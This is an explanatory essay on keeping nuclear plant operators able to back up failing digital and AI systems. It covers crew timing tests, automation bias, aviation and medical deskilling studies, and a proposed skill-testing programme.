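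The applicant then times every crew on a simulator that reproduces the plant. Each crew must be made up of the people who would do the job and be no larger than the analysis assumed. The crews' average time must be within the estimate, and each crew's time plus a margin must be less than the time available. Suppose the estimate is 23 minutes and five crews finish in 19, 21, 22, 23 and 28 minutes. Their average of 22.6 minutes meets the first criterion. With a margin of six minutes, however, the slowest crew comes to 34 minutes, which is too long, so the action fails the test. The second criterion is strict, but it allows for the chance that the slowest crew is on shift when the action is needed.

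Simulations of a shared failure of the digital protection system should include various software faults and display failures. An applicant who tests only with working displays would measure the 23 minutes but miss the 33 minutes that applies when the displays fail.

If the crews are too slow, the staff advise the applicant to change the design and, if no manual approach works, to consider automating the action. An applicant who automates it is back to building a second automatic system and showing that it does not share the first one's flaw.

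After approval, the plant does not have to repeat the full test, but it must have controls that give "reasonable confidence" that operators keep the necessary skills. It keeps the monitoring results on site and does not have to report them to the NRC. This matters when the time margin is small. If lack of practice lengthened diagnosis from 10 minutes to 18, the total would be 31 minutes and operators would act too late, even with perfect displays. The NRC would learn of the delay only if its inspectors asked for the records or the plant reported the problem.

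### What the operator adds

The rule for two pumps also applies to a computer and a person, so what matters is how often the operator fails when the automation has already failed. Suppose the automation fails once in 10,000 demands:

| Operator | Fails when needed | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Well prepared, with independent information | 1 time in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| Poorly prepared, with independent information | 1 time in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
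| Misled by the same software half the time | about 1 time in 2 | about 5 in 100,000 |

The well-prepared operator makes the plant a hundred times safer against this failure, but the misled one makes it only about twice as safe. The last row could describe the operators in the time example if half of all software failures also corrupted the displays and delayed detection to 18 minutes, because even the best crew would then act too late in that half.

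The table also helps to decide where to spend money. Let *m* be the share of software failures that also mislead the operator, and *h* the chance that the operator fails with good information. Then:

P(operator fails) = *m* + (1 − *m*)*h*

If *m* is one half, training that cuts *h* from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 reduces joint failures by only about 8 per cent, from 5.5 to 5.05 in 100,000. Independent displays would bring *m* close to zero and reduce joint failures by more than 80 per cent, even if the operator stays poorly prepared. So a plant whose displays share the software's flaws should fix the displays first. After that, training becomes the better investment, because it can cut the remaining joint failures by a factor of ten.

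Even a small *m* can outweigh the benefit of a well-prepared operator. If the software misleads such an operator one time in ten, the software and the operator both fail on about 1.1 in 100,000 demands, slightly more often than with a poorly prepared operator who is never misled.

Analysts rarely know *m*, but the NRC guidance gives them ways to account for it. In the staff's example, a plant replaces its analogue alarm panels with digital ones. A shared fault in the new panels would not disable any protective equipment, but it could stop operators from taking the actions assumed in the safety analysis. The analyst may assume that the operators always fail in that situation, or recalculate their chance of error and justify the new figure, for instance by pointing to other instruments that would reveal the problem.

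### How the fault reaches the operator

The best-known way a software fault can keep operators from stepping in is through displays that depend on the same software. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators could see little wrong because the program that should have warned them had failed.

*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) considers several uses of AI in a nuclear control room, including as an adviser to operators. Bye works at IFE, a Norwegian research institute that has studied control rooms for decades. A serious disturbance can set off far more alarms than anyone can read, and operators often judge the state of the plant from the overall pattern. In one use, an AI would pick out the alarms that matter. In another, it would suggest what has gone wrong or which procedure to follow.

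Software that advises operators can spread a fault even if it shares no code with the protection system. If it reads the same sensor data over the same network, it will receive the same false value and may give operators a convincing explanation for it. An alarm filter can also hide the one alarm that does not fit with the rest. Bye suggests using a filter to supplement the operators' own analysis of the alarms. This is safer than replacing their analysis, but only if they still look at the full list when they are busy.

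Bye would base the regulation of a tool on whether it directly influences the plant in real time. An engineer who uses AI to search reports of past events has time to check the results. If the same tool gives advice in the control room during an event, he argues, it needs the same scrutiny as any other control-room adviser. Several American plants already have AI assistants that search past events. A plant could start using one for real-time advice without buying anything new, by putting it on a control-room screen.

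The third route is training. In August Nuclearn (2026) announced an agreement with GSE Solutions, which makes training simulators for reactors. GSE will build Nuclearn's AI into its simulators, where it will help instructors write scenarios, summarise how trainees performed, adapt quizzes to them, and explain the physics of their own plant. Nuclearn also plans to use simulator data in its own products, including one that supports operators' decisions.

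The two companies have not announced that one model will both train operators and advise them. If one model did both, the same error could affect an operator twice. Suppose the model's training material wrongly describes a certain rise in pressure as harmless. A trainee learns this in the simulator and passes a quiz that the same model marks. Years later, the operator asks the model about a real rise in pressure and gets the same wrong answer, which seems to be confirmed because it matches what the operator remembers.

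If the AI seldom writes scenarios about events that were rare in its training data, crews will seldom practise them, and the adviser may be weak on the same events. A plant that used AI-written scenarios to time its crews could also miss the display failure that slows their response. GSE's chief executive, Ravi Khanna, said that training would remain "validated, repeatable, traceable". Those properties should help instructors find wrong explanations, but they are less likely to reveal missing scenarios, because an instructor can't trace an event that was never proposed. Instructors could guard against this by writing some scenarios themselves from accident reports.

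### Automation bias

Independent displays do not help an operator who stops looking at them. Automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily, leads to two kinds of error. An operator may do nothing because no alarm has sounded (an error of omission), or follow a wrong instruction despite other evidence against it (an error of commission).

*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (2026), by Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a Washington think tank, collects the main experiments and applies them to nuclear safety. In one, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues asked pilots whether they would shut down an engine because of a false automated alert. Pilots who had said no shut it down anyway when the alert appeared in a cockpit simulator. Testing operators with a faulty display is therefore more reliable than asking them whether they would trust one.

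The best measurements come from medicine. In a 2023 randomised study across 13 American states, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases to diagnose, some with help from an AI model. An accurate model raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. When explanations were added to the biased model's answers, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the level without AI, which was not a statistically significant improvement over the biased model without explanations.

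A rough calculation from these figures suggests that clinicians would be no worse off on average with a tool that behaved like the accurate model on about 72 to 80 per cent of cases and like the biased one on the rest. Many tools could be accurate that often, so a hospital may reasonably adopt one. But a safety analysis counts on the operator only when the software has failed, so the relevant figure is the 11.3-point loss rather than the average benefit.

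Other studies that Stein cites had similar results. Hospital residents' accuracy in reading heart traces fell from 57 to 48 per cent when researchers deliberately gave them wrong computer readings. In several studies of decision aids, clinicians who received automated advice changed a correct answer to a wrong one 6 to 11 per cent of the time. Good advice can also help. After doctors consulted GPT-4 in a trial with chest-pain cases, their accuracy rose from 47 to 65 per cent for one group of patients and from 63 to 80 per cent for another.

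These effects may differ in size in a control room. A reactor crew can check a mechanical gauge, which a clinician reading a written case cannot do, and it also works from procedures and rehearses failures. On the other hand, the participants in the 2023 study deferred to the model even without the usual time pressure.

Experts are less prone to the bias than novices but still show it. Adding a second person may not help much. In one experiment, teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag, perhaps because each member assumed someone else had checked. Training works better if it exposes people to real automation failures than if it only warns them that failures happen. People also made fewer errors of both kinds when they felt personally accountable for the result, while having to follow a procedure gave less protection.

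Training and culture can also create the bias. In 2003, crews of American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people, after the system classified the aircraft as threats. A later analysis blamed unwarranted trust in those classifications and training that put too little emphasis on checking them independently.

Stein writes about slower work, the review of safety documents, where engineers checking AI-assisted analyses may have months to decide. He argues that the extra time removes some of the pressure to accept an answer but introduces other risks. Reviewers who find the AI right month after month may stop sampling the evidence, and may come to assume that nothing is wrong when it flags nothing. For findings important to safety, he recommends that a qualified reviewer form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer. He also recommends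 that managers plant errors from time to time and record how many the reviewers find. This test would help settle the argument about AI-drafted licence applications.

He bases his warning on other fields. He acknowledges that regulators have so far made little use of such tools, so there is hardly any direct evidence about nuclear reviewers. His recommendations are still sensible, because they would produce that evidence. If reviewers catch a smaller share of planted errors from one year to the next, the organisation will know that its human check is weakening.

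Bye also offers a remedy that he calls perhaps "too wild". An AI adviser could deliberately mix good and bad suggestions so that operators always had to think for themselves. In a real emergency, each bad suggestion would use up minutes that the crew might not have. The idea would be safer in a simulator, where a wrong diagnosis does no harm.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation agency, the BEA, published its final report in 2012.

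The aircraft measured its speed with three probes of the same model, so all three had the same weakness. At about 35,000 feet, they passed through the same cloud, and ice crystals blocked them at almost the same time. The flight computers received speeds that did not agree, and the autopilot disconnected, as its designers had intended.

The backup was the crew, with two co-pilots at the controls while the captain rested. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

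Neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable speed readings there. The autopilot normally did that flying, so they had little chance to learn it on the job. The stall warning was also confusing. It sounded for almost a minute, then stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers treated it as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed reading became valid again and the warning came back.

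Stein cautions against explaining the accident by automation bias alone, and the sequence of events supports him. The autopilot had handed control to the pilots, so they were not blindly following it. They lacked practice, misread the situation and had very little time. The case illustrates why the NRC examines information, training and time together. Other crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and kept control, so a human backup could work, but it was much less reliable than one would expect from having three probes and two pilots.

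### Designing reactors that need no operator

Some designers instead want to make the operator unnecessary. A reactor with passive safety relies on physical effects, such as gravity and the natural circulation of hot water, to cool itself without pumps or commands. If it can survive any software failure unaided, the operator's speed and skill no longer matter in that event. Operators can also make an accident worse. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators cut it back because they wrongly believed that the reactor had too much water, and part of the core melted.

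The other argument is cost. Purdue engineer Stylianos Chatzidakis said in the university's *At the nation's only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026) that the aim is for staff in a control room hundreds or thousands of miles away to be able to monitor several small reactors at once, which would reduce the cost of operating and maintaining them.

According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026), researchers in Idaho adjusted the power of Purdue's reactor in Indiana through a cloud service in Virginia. They first used a conventional digital control loop, then added a model trained by trial and error in a simulation of the reactor. The system moved an auxiliary control rod to smooth out small changes in power, and nobody on site had to move a rod by hand.

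The test shows that remote automatic control is possible in steady operation, but it provides little evidence about accidents. Purdue's reactor produces about as much power as ten microwave ovens use, whereas a large power reactor gives off well over a hundred megawatts of heat just after it shuts down, and that heat has to be removed. The reactor's own safety systems could also override the AI throughout, as the Idaho National Laboratory team emphasised. The AI operated within limits that other equipment enforced, and the experiment did not test whether a plant could do without that equipment or without people.

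In the United States, the long-standing licensing rules still require a minimum number of operators at ordinary power reactors, and a company that wants fewer has to apply for an exemption. The NRC staff then judge whether the smallest proposed crew can complete its most demanding tasks accurately and on time, without an excessive workload. They also consider whether operators in a highly automated plant may have so little to do that they stop paying attention and fail to act in time.

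Remote operation would also weaken the operator as a backup. An operator in a distant control room sees only what the digital link carries, so a software fault that disables the automation could also leave the operator with false information or none. This would raise *m* in the earlier formula. If one control centre ran ten reactors, all ten would also share that centre as a component.

### Accidents that nobody had designed for

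Bye replies that some of the designers' assumptions will turn out to be wrong. Passive cooling protects a reactor in the situations its engineers analysed, provided the pipes and valves match the drawings. In other situations, the plant needs someone who can work out a response that no procedure covers. Bye would accept an autonomous reactor where the worst outcome is tolerable, perhaps deep underground in a remote place or on the moon. For normal industrial plants, he expects regulators to keep requiring human oversight.

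Real cases support his general argument. In July 1989 an engine broke up on a United Airlines DC-10 over Iowa, and the debris cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems. The pilots had no working flight controls and no procedure for flying without them, because the designers had thought such a loss practically impossible. They steered by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines, with help from an instructor who was on board as a passenger. The aircraft crashed on landing at Sioux City, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived.

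The March 2011 tsunami that led to the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi also knocked out the seawater cooling of three of the four reactors at the neighbouring nuclear plant, Fukushima Daini. Staff there found which power supplies still worked, brought in replacement motors and laid about nine kilometres of heavy cable, largely by hand, in little more than a day. All four reactors were in cold shutdown by 15 March.

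These cases don't prove that people are generally reliable in unforeseen accidents. They are famous because people succeeded, and nobody has counted the times when improvising failed or did harm. Three Mile Island was one such failure, though it is not simply an argument for automation. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because of a control room light that showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. A display of the valve's actual position would have given them a much better chance of recognizing the problem.

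Passive safety is the better protection against failures the engineers foresaw, because a reactor that cools itself avoids the 30-minute race. Other failures still require a trained crew, and some of that work has to be done on site, as laying the cables at Fukushima Daini did. A company running a fleet of reactors remotely would still need people who could reach each site quickly and who knew the plant well enough to repair it without its software.

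## Measuring how far operators lose their skills

The better a plant's software works, the less its operators practise working without it. Operators who once ran the plant by hand may still be able to do so when the software fails, but their successors may never have learned how. Researchers have looked for skill loss in pilots, doctors, programmers and control-room crews, and have found it in some skills but not others.

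### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how automation can weaken the people who are supposed to back it up. She was a psychologist at University College London and wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aviation. Her reasoning runs as follows:

1. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate as much as they can. The operators keep whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks.
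2. The operators also have to watch the automation and take over if it goes wrong.
3. Taking over requires skills that people keep only by using them, and the automation now does the routine work in which operators used to practise.
4. Operators take over when something is already wrong with the process, so they need more skill than usual at a time when they have less.
5. The most successful automation, which hardly ever needs help, may therefore require the most investment in training.

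Watching the automation is also hard, because even a highly motivated person cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Plants therefore rely on alarms, but Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarms stopped working, as they did in Ohio 20 years later. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Calling a supervisor may not help either, since the supervisor may be just as out of practice.

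Some operators evidently wanted to keep their skills. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual.

Her paper draws on other people's studies and contains no new experiment. The third step is the crucial one, and it could be true of some skills but not others.

### Four kinds of loss

Bainbridge treated hand skills, diagnosis and awareness of the plant's present state separately, and worried about later generations of operators as well. Each loss needs its own test:

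| Loss | Why automation may cause it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Hand skills | Operators no longer make fine adjustments themselves | Ask for a change of level or power by hand, and record the time, the number of actions and any overshoot |
| Diagnosis | Operators seldom have to work out a cause, and people forget knowledge they don't use | Introduce a fault in a simulator, and record whether operators notice it, check other instruments, find the cause and prevent harm |
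| Awareness of the plant's present state | Operators who are not in control have less reason to keep predicting what the plant will do | Stop a simulation and ask what the plant is doing and what will happen next |
| Skills that newcomers never acquire | The automation did the work while they were learning | Compare people who learned with the tool and without it, with the tool switched off for both |

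An experienced operator adjusts a process by hand with few actions, and the output moves smoothly to its new level. A beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. An operator who is out of practice may do the same, which makes it harder to tell whether odd behaviour on the screen comes from a fault in the plant or from the operator's own clumsy adjustment.

Unlike the other three, awareness of the plant's current state can be missing even in an operator who is in perfect practice. According to Bainbridge, operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly takes over from automation has had no chance to do this.

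Researchers commonly measure operators' situation awareness with SAGAT, in which they pause a simulation to question the operators, or with SART, in which operators rate their own awareness. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, object that such methods miss how awareness changes during an accident. They used 212 event reports from Chinese nuclear plants and a set of simulator trials to build a model that tracks awareness over time. The model's predictions differed from SART scores by about 14 per cent on average. However, SART relies on self-ratings, and a crew misled by its software might rate its awareness highly.

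The fourth loss is easy to overlook because newcomers have no earlier performance to compare with. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on staff who had run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills.

### Pilots kept their hand skills better than their judgement

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator for about five hours each. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience. All had learned to fly by hand on basic instruments, but only two still practised, even occasionally, with the autopilot off and without the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which control movements to make. None still practised navigating with radio beacons alone.

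The pilots' hand-flying skills had lasted fairly well. During the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from 4 of 48 assigned speeds with full automation, 11 of 48 when flying by hand with the flight director, and 7 of 48 when flying by hand without it. These differences were not statistically significant. The pilots had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, missing 14 of the 64 speeds assigned while they flew by hand. Casner and colleagues call this rustiness and recommend some extra practice.

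The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the radio beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But they lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing if they could not see the runway, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the permitted height. Four failed to begin a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot made no such error.

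The researchers also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that would normally have warned the crew:

| Fault | Commented that something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Found the cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude |
| One heading indicator was wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
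| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Almost every pilot noticed each fault, but many did not respond in time to prevent the consequences. The third fault resembled the one on Air France 447. Fourteen of the 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five also added thrust, and eight of the 16 set off the warning at least four times. The pilots would have scored nearly full marks on a test that recorded only whether they noticed a problem.

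Seven of the pilots said they at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training, but they did no better than the others. The researchers suggest that such training may repeat a few familiar failures, so pilots learn those failures without learning how to investigate a new one.

The results fit Bainbridge's argument about diagnosis better than her claim that physical skills deteriorate. They do not prove that the pilots had got worse, because Casner and colleagues tested them only once. Some might have made the same mistakes 20 years earlier. The sample was also small. The copilot was working with the researchers and carried out instructions but gave no advice, whereas a real copilot might have caught some of the errors.

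Better evidence of decay comes from an older experiment, which Casner and colleagues describe. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported training people to fly on instruments, keeping them from flying for four months, and testing them again. Their hand skills held up well, but their ability to remember procedures, picture the aircraft's position and recognise abnormal situations had declined significantly. Unlike the 747 study, this experiment had a baseline, but its participants had stopped flying altogether. Airline pilots and reactor operators work every week and might keep in practice by following what the automation does.

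Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight or something else. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers think these pilots may have lost skill because they had stopped following the automation closely. But an inattentive pilot would also do badly during the session without having lost any skill, and a single session isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

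### Doctors after AI arrived

In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. AI tools can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors performed without an AI tool after their centres had introduced it. Four Polish centres began using the tool in late 2021 as part of a trial in which the date of each examination determined whether doctors worked with AI. The team compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had about 28 years of experience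 on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The result was similar when the team adjusted for patients' age, sex and reason for examination. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the missing cases were probably mostly less serious.

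This was an observational study, and the doctors' circumstances changed at the same time as the tool. Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), said the heavier workload could have lowered detection. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which could partly be an ordinary return towards the average.

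The study's own figures are another reason for caution. On days when doctors used the tool, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, below the 28.4 per cent they had achieved before it arrived. Earlier randomised trials had found that AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. Either the doctors had declined so much that the tool did not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the first explanation, though their data can't rule out the second. They suggest that some of the gain in the earlier trials appeared only because doctors who were used to AI had become worse without it, which made the tool look better.

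A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
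|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly better or worse after the tool was removed than before it was introduced. The trial was large enough to make a big lasting loss among the experienced doctors unlikely, but a moderate loss remains possible. By a rough calculation, its confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2. The trial also didn't count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which might be the first ones a less attentive doctor would miss.

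The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether by the final phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear once the tool is gone. The experienced doctors in their study gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

If the harm is temporary, the Polish doctors had probably not lost an ability built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it. A missed adenoma is just as dangerous to the patient whether the doctor has lost skill or focus, and the same is true of an operator's mistake at a reactor. Like the Polish doctors, an operator whose AI adviser fails has been using it until then, and has no months without it in which to recover old habits.

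The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al (2026)* describes a longer study that followed 53 doctors for three years. In examinations without AI, high detectors continued to improve and low detectors showed no significant change. This is encouraging, but doctors also gain experience in three years, so the tool may still have slowed their improvement. To find out, researchers would need to follow similar doctors who never used it.

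The colonoscopy evidence suggests that unassisted performance may drop soon after a tool is introduced, even among experts, but it doesn't establish how large the drop is or that the tool causes it. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors alternate between long exposure to AI and working without it. Such trials would provide better evidence.

### People who learn with the tool

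*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied people who were still learning a skill, rather than experts who had it before the tool arrived. In the study, 52 programmers worked on tasks with a code library that was new to them, and a randomly chosen group could use an AI assistant. The assistant did not make people significantly faster. In a quiz soon afterwards, which everyone took without AI, the assisted group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent.

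Among the programmers who used the assistant, those who asked it to explain ideas tended to learn more than those who had it write the code. The experiment was too short to show whether the assisted programmers would have caught up after a few weeks on the job, but its random assignment makes it stronger evidence of cause than the Polish study.

Medicine offers a contrary example. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked back at six doctors, some of whom had learned colonoscopy with AI and some without, and concluded that AI in training improved the quality of trainees' later work. With so few people, a few unusually able trainees could account for the difference. But the result is plausible, because a tool that marks an overlooked polyp immediately shows the trainee what polyps look like, while one that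 writes a whole program leaves the learner with less to work out.

The results for the inexperienced doctors in Norway are harder to interpret. After the team adjusted for differences between patients, the doctors' detection rate was almost the same in the last phase as in the first, although an average of about 17 months had passed. The tool may have done them no harm, but they might have improved in that time without it. Some performed very few examinations in the last phase, one only 14, and the study had no group of trainees who worked without AI throughout.

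In a plant, an AI tool's effect on trainees probably depends on what it does for them. Trainees might learn from a tool that points out a reading they overlooked after they have attempted a diagnosis, but they may be unable to make a diagnosis themselves if the tool always supplies it first.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Another group of experiments compares degrees of automation, meaning how much of the work the machine does. At the lowest degree, the machine only gathers information. At successively higher degrees, it also interprets the information, recommends an action, and carries it out.

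Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined the results of 18 experiments. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while the machine worked properly, but they performed worse and had a poorer grasp of the situation when it failed. The harm was most likely when the machine selected actions as well as analysing information. On this evidence, a tool that sorts alarms should be less risky than one that chooses the procedure.

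These experiments tested people over a short period, so they mainly measured awareness of the system's current state. Someone who has used a system for an afternoon has had little time to forget anything, but may still not know what it was doing when it stopped.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning tested the same prediction in a nuclear control-room simulator. They reported that they did not find the expected trade-off, in which more automation improves normal work but worsens performance after a failure. Their result matters because nuclear regulators would have to apply the prediction in this setting.

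Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. They objected to the type of automation, the lack of a measure of routine performance and the way awareness was assessed. They also thought the experiment might have included too few people to detect an effect.

Three explanations for the disagreement seem plausible, and each has different consequences for a plant:

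- **Trained crews.** Professional operators already know the plant, work as a team and follow procedures. A participant who learned a laboratory task that morning has nothing to fall back on. If this is the reason, more automation is safe only as long as crews keep their knowledge.
- **Realistic tasks.** In a laboratory, the automation may do nearly the whole job, so its failure changes everything. In a control room it may do one job among many, and the crew continues to follow the rest of the plant. The protection would then disappear if AI took over most of the other jobs as well.
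- **Small samples.** Suppose automation slows crews by half a standard deviation, usually considered a moderate effect. An experiment with ten crews in each of two groups would miss it about four times in five. For an 80 per cent chance of finding it, the researchers would need about 64 crews in each group. Designs that test the same crew under both conditions need fewer, but licensed crews are scarce and expensive to borrow.

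A small sample can explain why an experiment found no effect, but it isn't evidence that the effect exists. Researchers could distinguish between the first two explanations by giving students and licensed operators the same tasks in the same simulator, first with one automated job and then with many. For now, the nuclear result is a good reason not to assume that an effect measured in a laboratory will be the same size in a control room, but it is not enough to show that the effect is absent there.

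### What is known about nuclear operators

Unlike the pilots and the doctors, licensed reactor operators train on simulators throughout their careers, and in the United States they have to pass an operating test every year. A 747 pilot may not have navigated by radio beacon for a decade, whereas a reactor crew regularly rehearses accidents that it will probably never see. These rehearsals should slow the decay of any skill they cover.

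However, passing the regular test does not show how much skill an operator has lost. A crew that completed a task with 12 minutes to spare one year and 3 minutes to spare the next would pass both times. If crews know from experience which kinds of accident examiners choose, the test also measures their preparation for those accidents more than their ability to diagnose an unfamiliar one. Such preparation may not help with unfamiliar accidents, since the pilots who had practised puzzling readings did no better.

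Bye asks whether people can intervene after a long period of only monitoring, whether their skills will degrade, and whether a new generation that has only ever monitored and reviewed will be able to intervene at all. He offers no data on these questions, but suggests that they may matter more in future if engineers use AI to design plants, because errors in the AI's models may leave latent failures for operators to deal with.

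The studies of pilots, doctors and programmers can't answer Bye's questions, and the control-room experiments only partly address them. Between them, they do not measure:

- how licensed operators' diagnosis changes over years of work with an AI adviser;
- how often an operator's simulator training has to cover a rare task to keep the skill;
- whether operators who learned their job with AI perform as well without it as those who learned earlier;
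- what happens to the skills of field operators, who read gauges and work valves outside the control room.

None of the studies described here show how long it would take a well-prepared operator to become a poorly prepared one, or whether this would happen at all with regular simulator training. Plant managers would have to measure this among their own operators.

### A skill test for one plant

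Suppose a plant is about to install an AI adviser in its control room to suggest what has gone wrong and what to do. The plant's safety analysis assumes that the crew will start emergency cooling within 30 minutes if the automatic system fails.

The plant should first set a pass mark based on the safety analysis. With the same six-minute margin as in the earlier example, every crew has to finish within 24 minutes. The plant should not use last year's average, because a gradual decline would then lower the pass mark every year. It should also check that the crew's action keeps the plant within its limits. The pilots who noticed the faulty altimeter but still left their altitude would fail such a test.

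Some actions should never depend on operators' skill. Bainbridge argued that failures which develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response, and that the plant should not be built if no such response is available and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

The plant has to measure each crew's baseline before introducing the adviser, because once operators have worked with it for a year, nobody can reconstruct how they would have performed without it. The plant tests each crew at least twice, since people often improve on a second attempt just by getting used to the test. It records separately how long crew members take to detect the failure, diagnose it and act, and which instruments they check.

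Ideally, operators at a similar plant that will receive the adviser later take the same tests. The Polish study had no such comparison group, so nobody can separate the effect of the AI from that of the extra patients.

**Crews then repeat the test without the tool**, for example every six months. The test should come with little notice, during a period when crews are using the tool in their daily work. If the plant withdrew the tool for a month beforehand, crews might recover their old habits and the test would miss the kind of drop seen in Poland.

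Two versions of the test are useful. In the first, the adviser is unavailable from the start, which tests whether the crew can still do the job. In the second, the adviser stops partway through an event, when the crew may not know what it had been doing or which of its suggestions were sound. A crew that does well in the first version and badly in the second has kept its skills but has not been keeping track of the plant's condition.

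**The scenarios have to be unfamiliar.** Bainbridge pointed out that trainers can't simulate a fault nobody has thought of. They can, however, choose a rare fault that the crew doesn't know. Two of the pilots' faults have close equivalents in a reactor. One water-level instrument could drift while the others stay correct, and a crew that compared them would find the error. Or shared software could make every level display show the same wrong value, and the crew would have to use a mechanical gauge or infer the level from the flow of water in and out.

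A crew will probably be faster the second time it sees a scenario, so the plant should prepare a set of scenarios and draw from it at random. The scenarios should be similar in difficulty, because an easier one could hide a real decline in skill and a harder one could suggest a decline that hasn't happened.

Operators who qualified after the plant introduced the adviser need a separate comparison. The plant can compare their results with those of operators who had the same amount of experience before then. This is another reason to keep baseline records for individual operators as well as whole crews.

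The following results are invented, with times in minutes:

| Crew | Before the adviser | A year later, without the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 19 |
| 2 | 19 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 21 | 23 |
| 5 | 22 | 25 |
| 6 | 23 | 26 |
| Average | 20.5 | 22.2 |

The average has risen by less than two minutes and is still below the 24-minute limit, but crews 5 and 6 now fail.

The adviser may not have caused the decline. If crews at the comparison plant also became nearly two minutes slower, the scenarios were probably harder that year. Crews 5 and 6 would still have to improve, because a real accident might be just as hard. A plant with only six crews can therefore judge whether they are good enough, but the industry would have to combine results from many plants to learn how the adviser affects operators in general.

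A testing programme would also need many plants to support an operator failure rate in a risk assessment. If six crews each take four tests a year and pass them all, the plant has 24 successes. By the 3/*n* rule, this shows with 95 per cent confidence only that crews fail less than about 12 per cent of the time. Showing that they fail less than once in 100 tests would take about 300 tests without a failure, or a year's results from 13 such plants. Even that assumes the tests are independent, and four passes by the same crew are weaker evidence than single passes by four different crews.

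## Keeping operators able to run and restore the system

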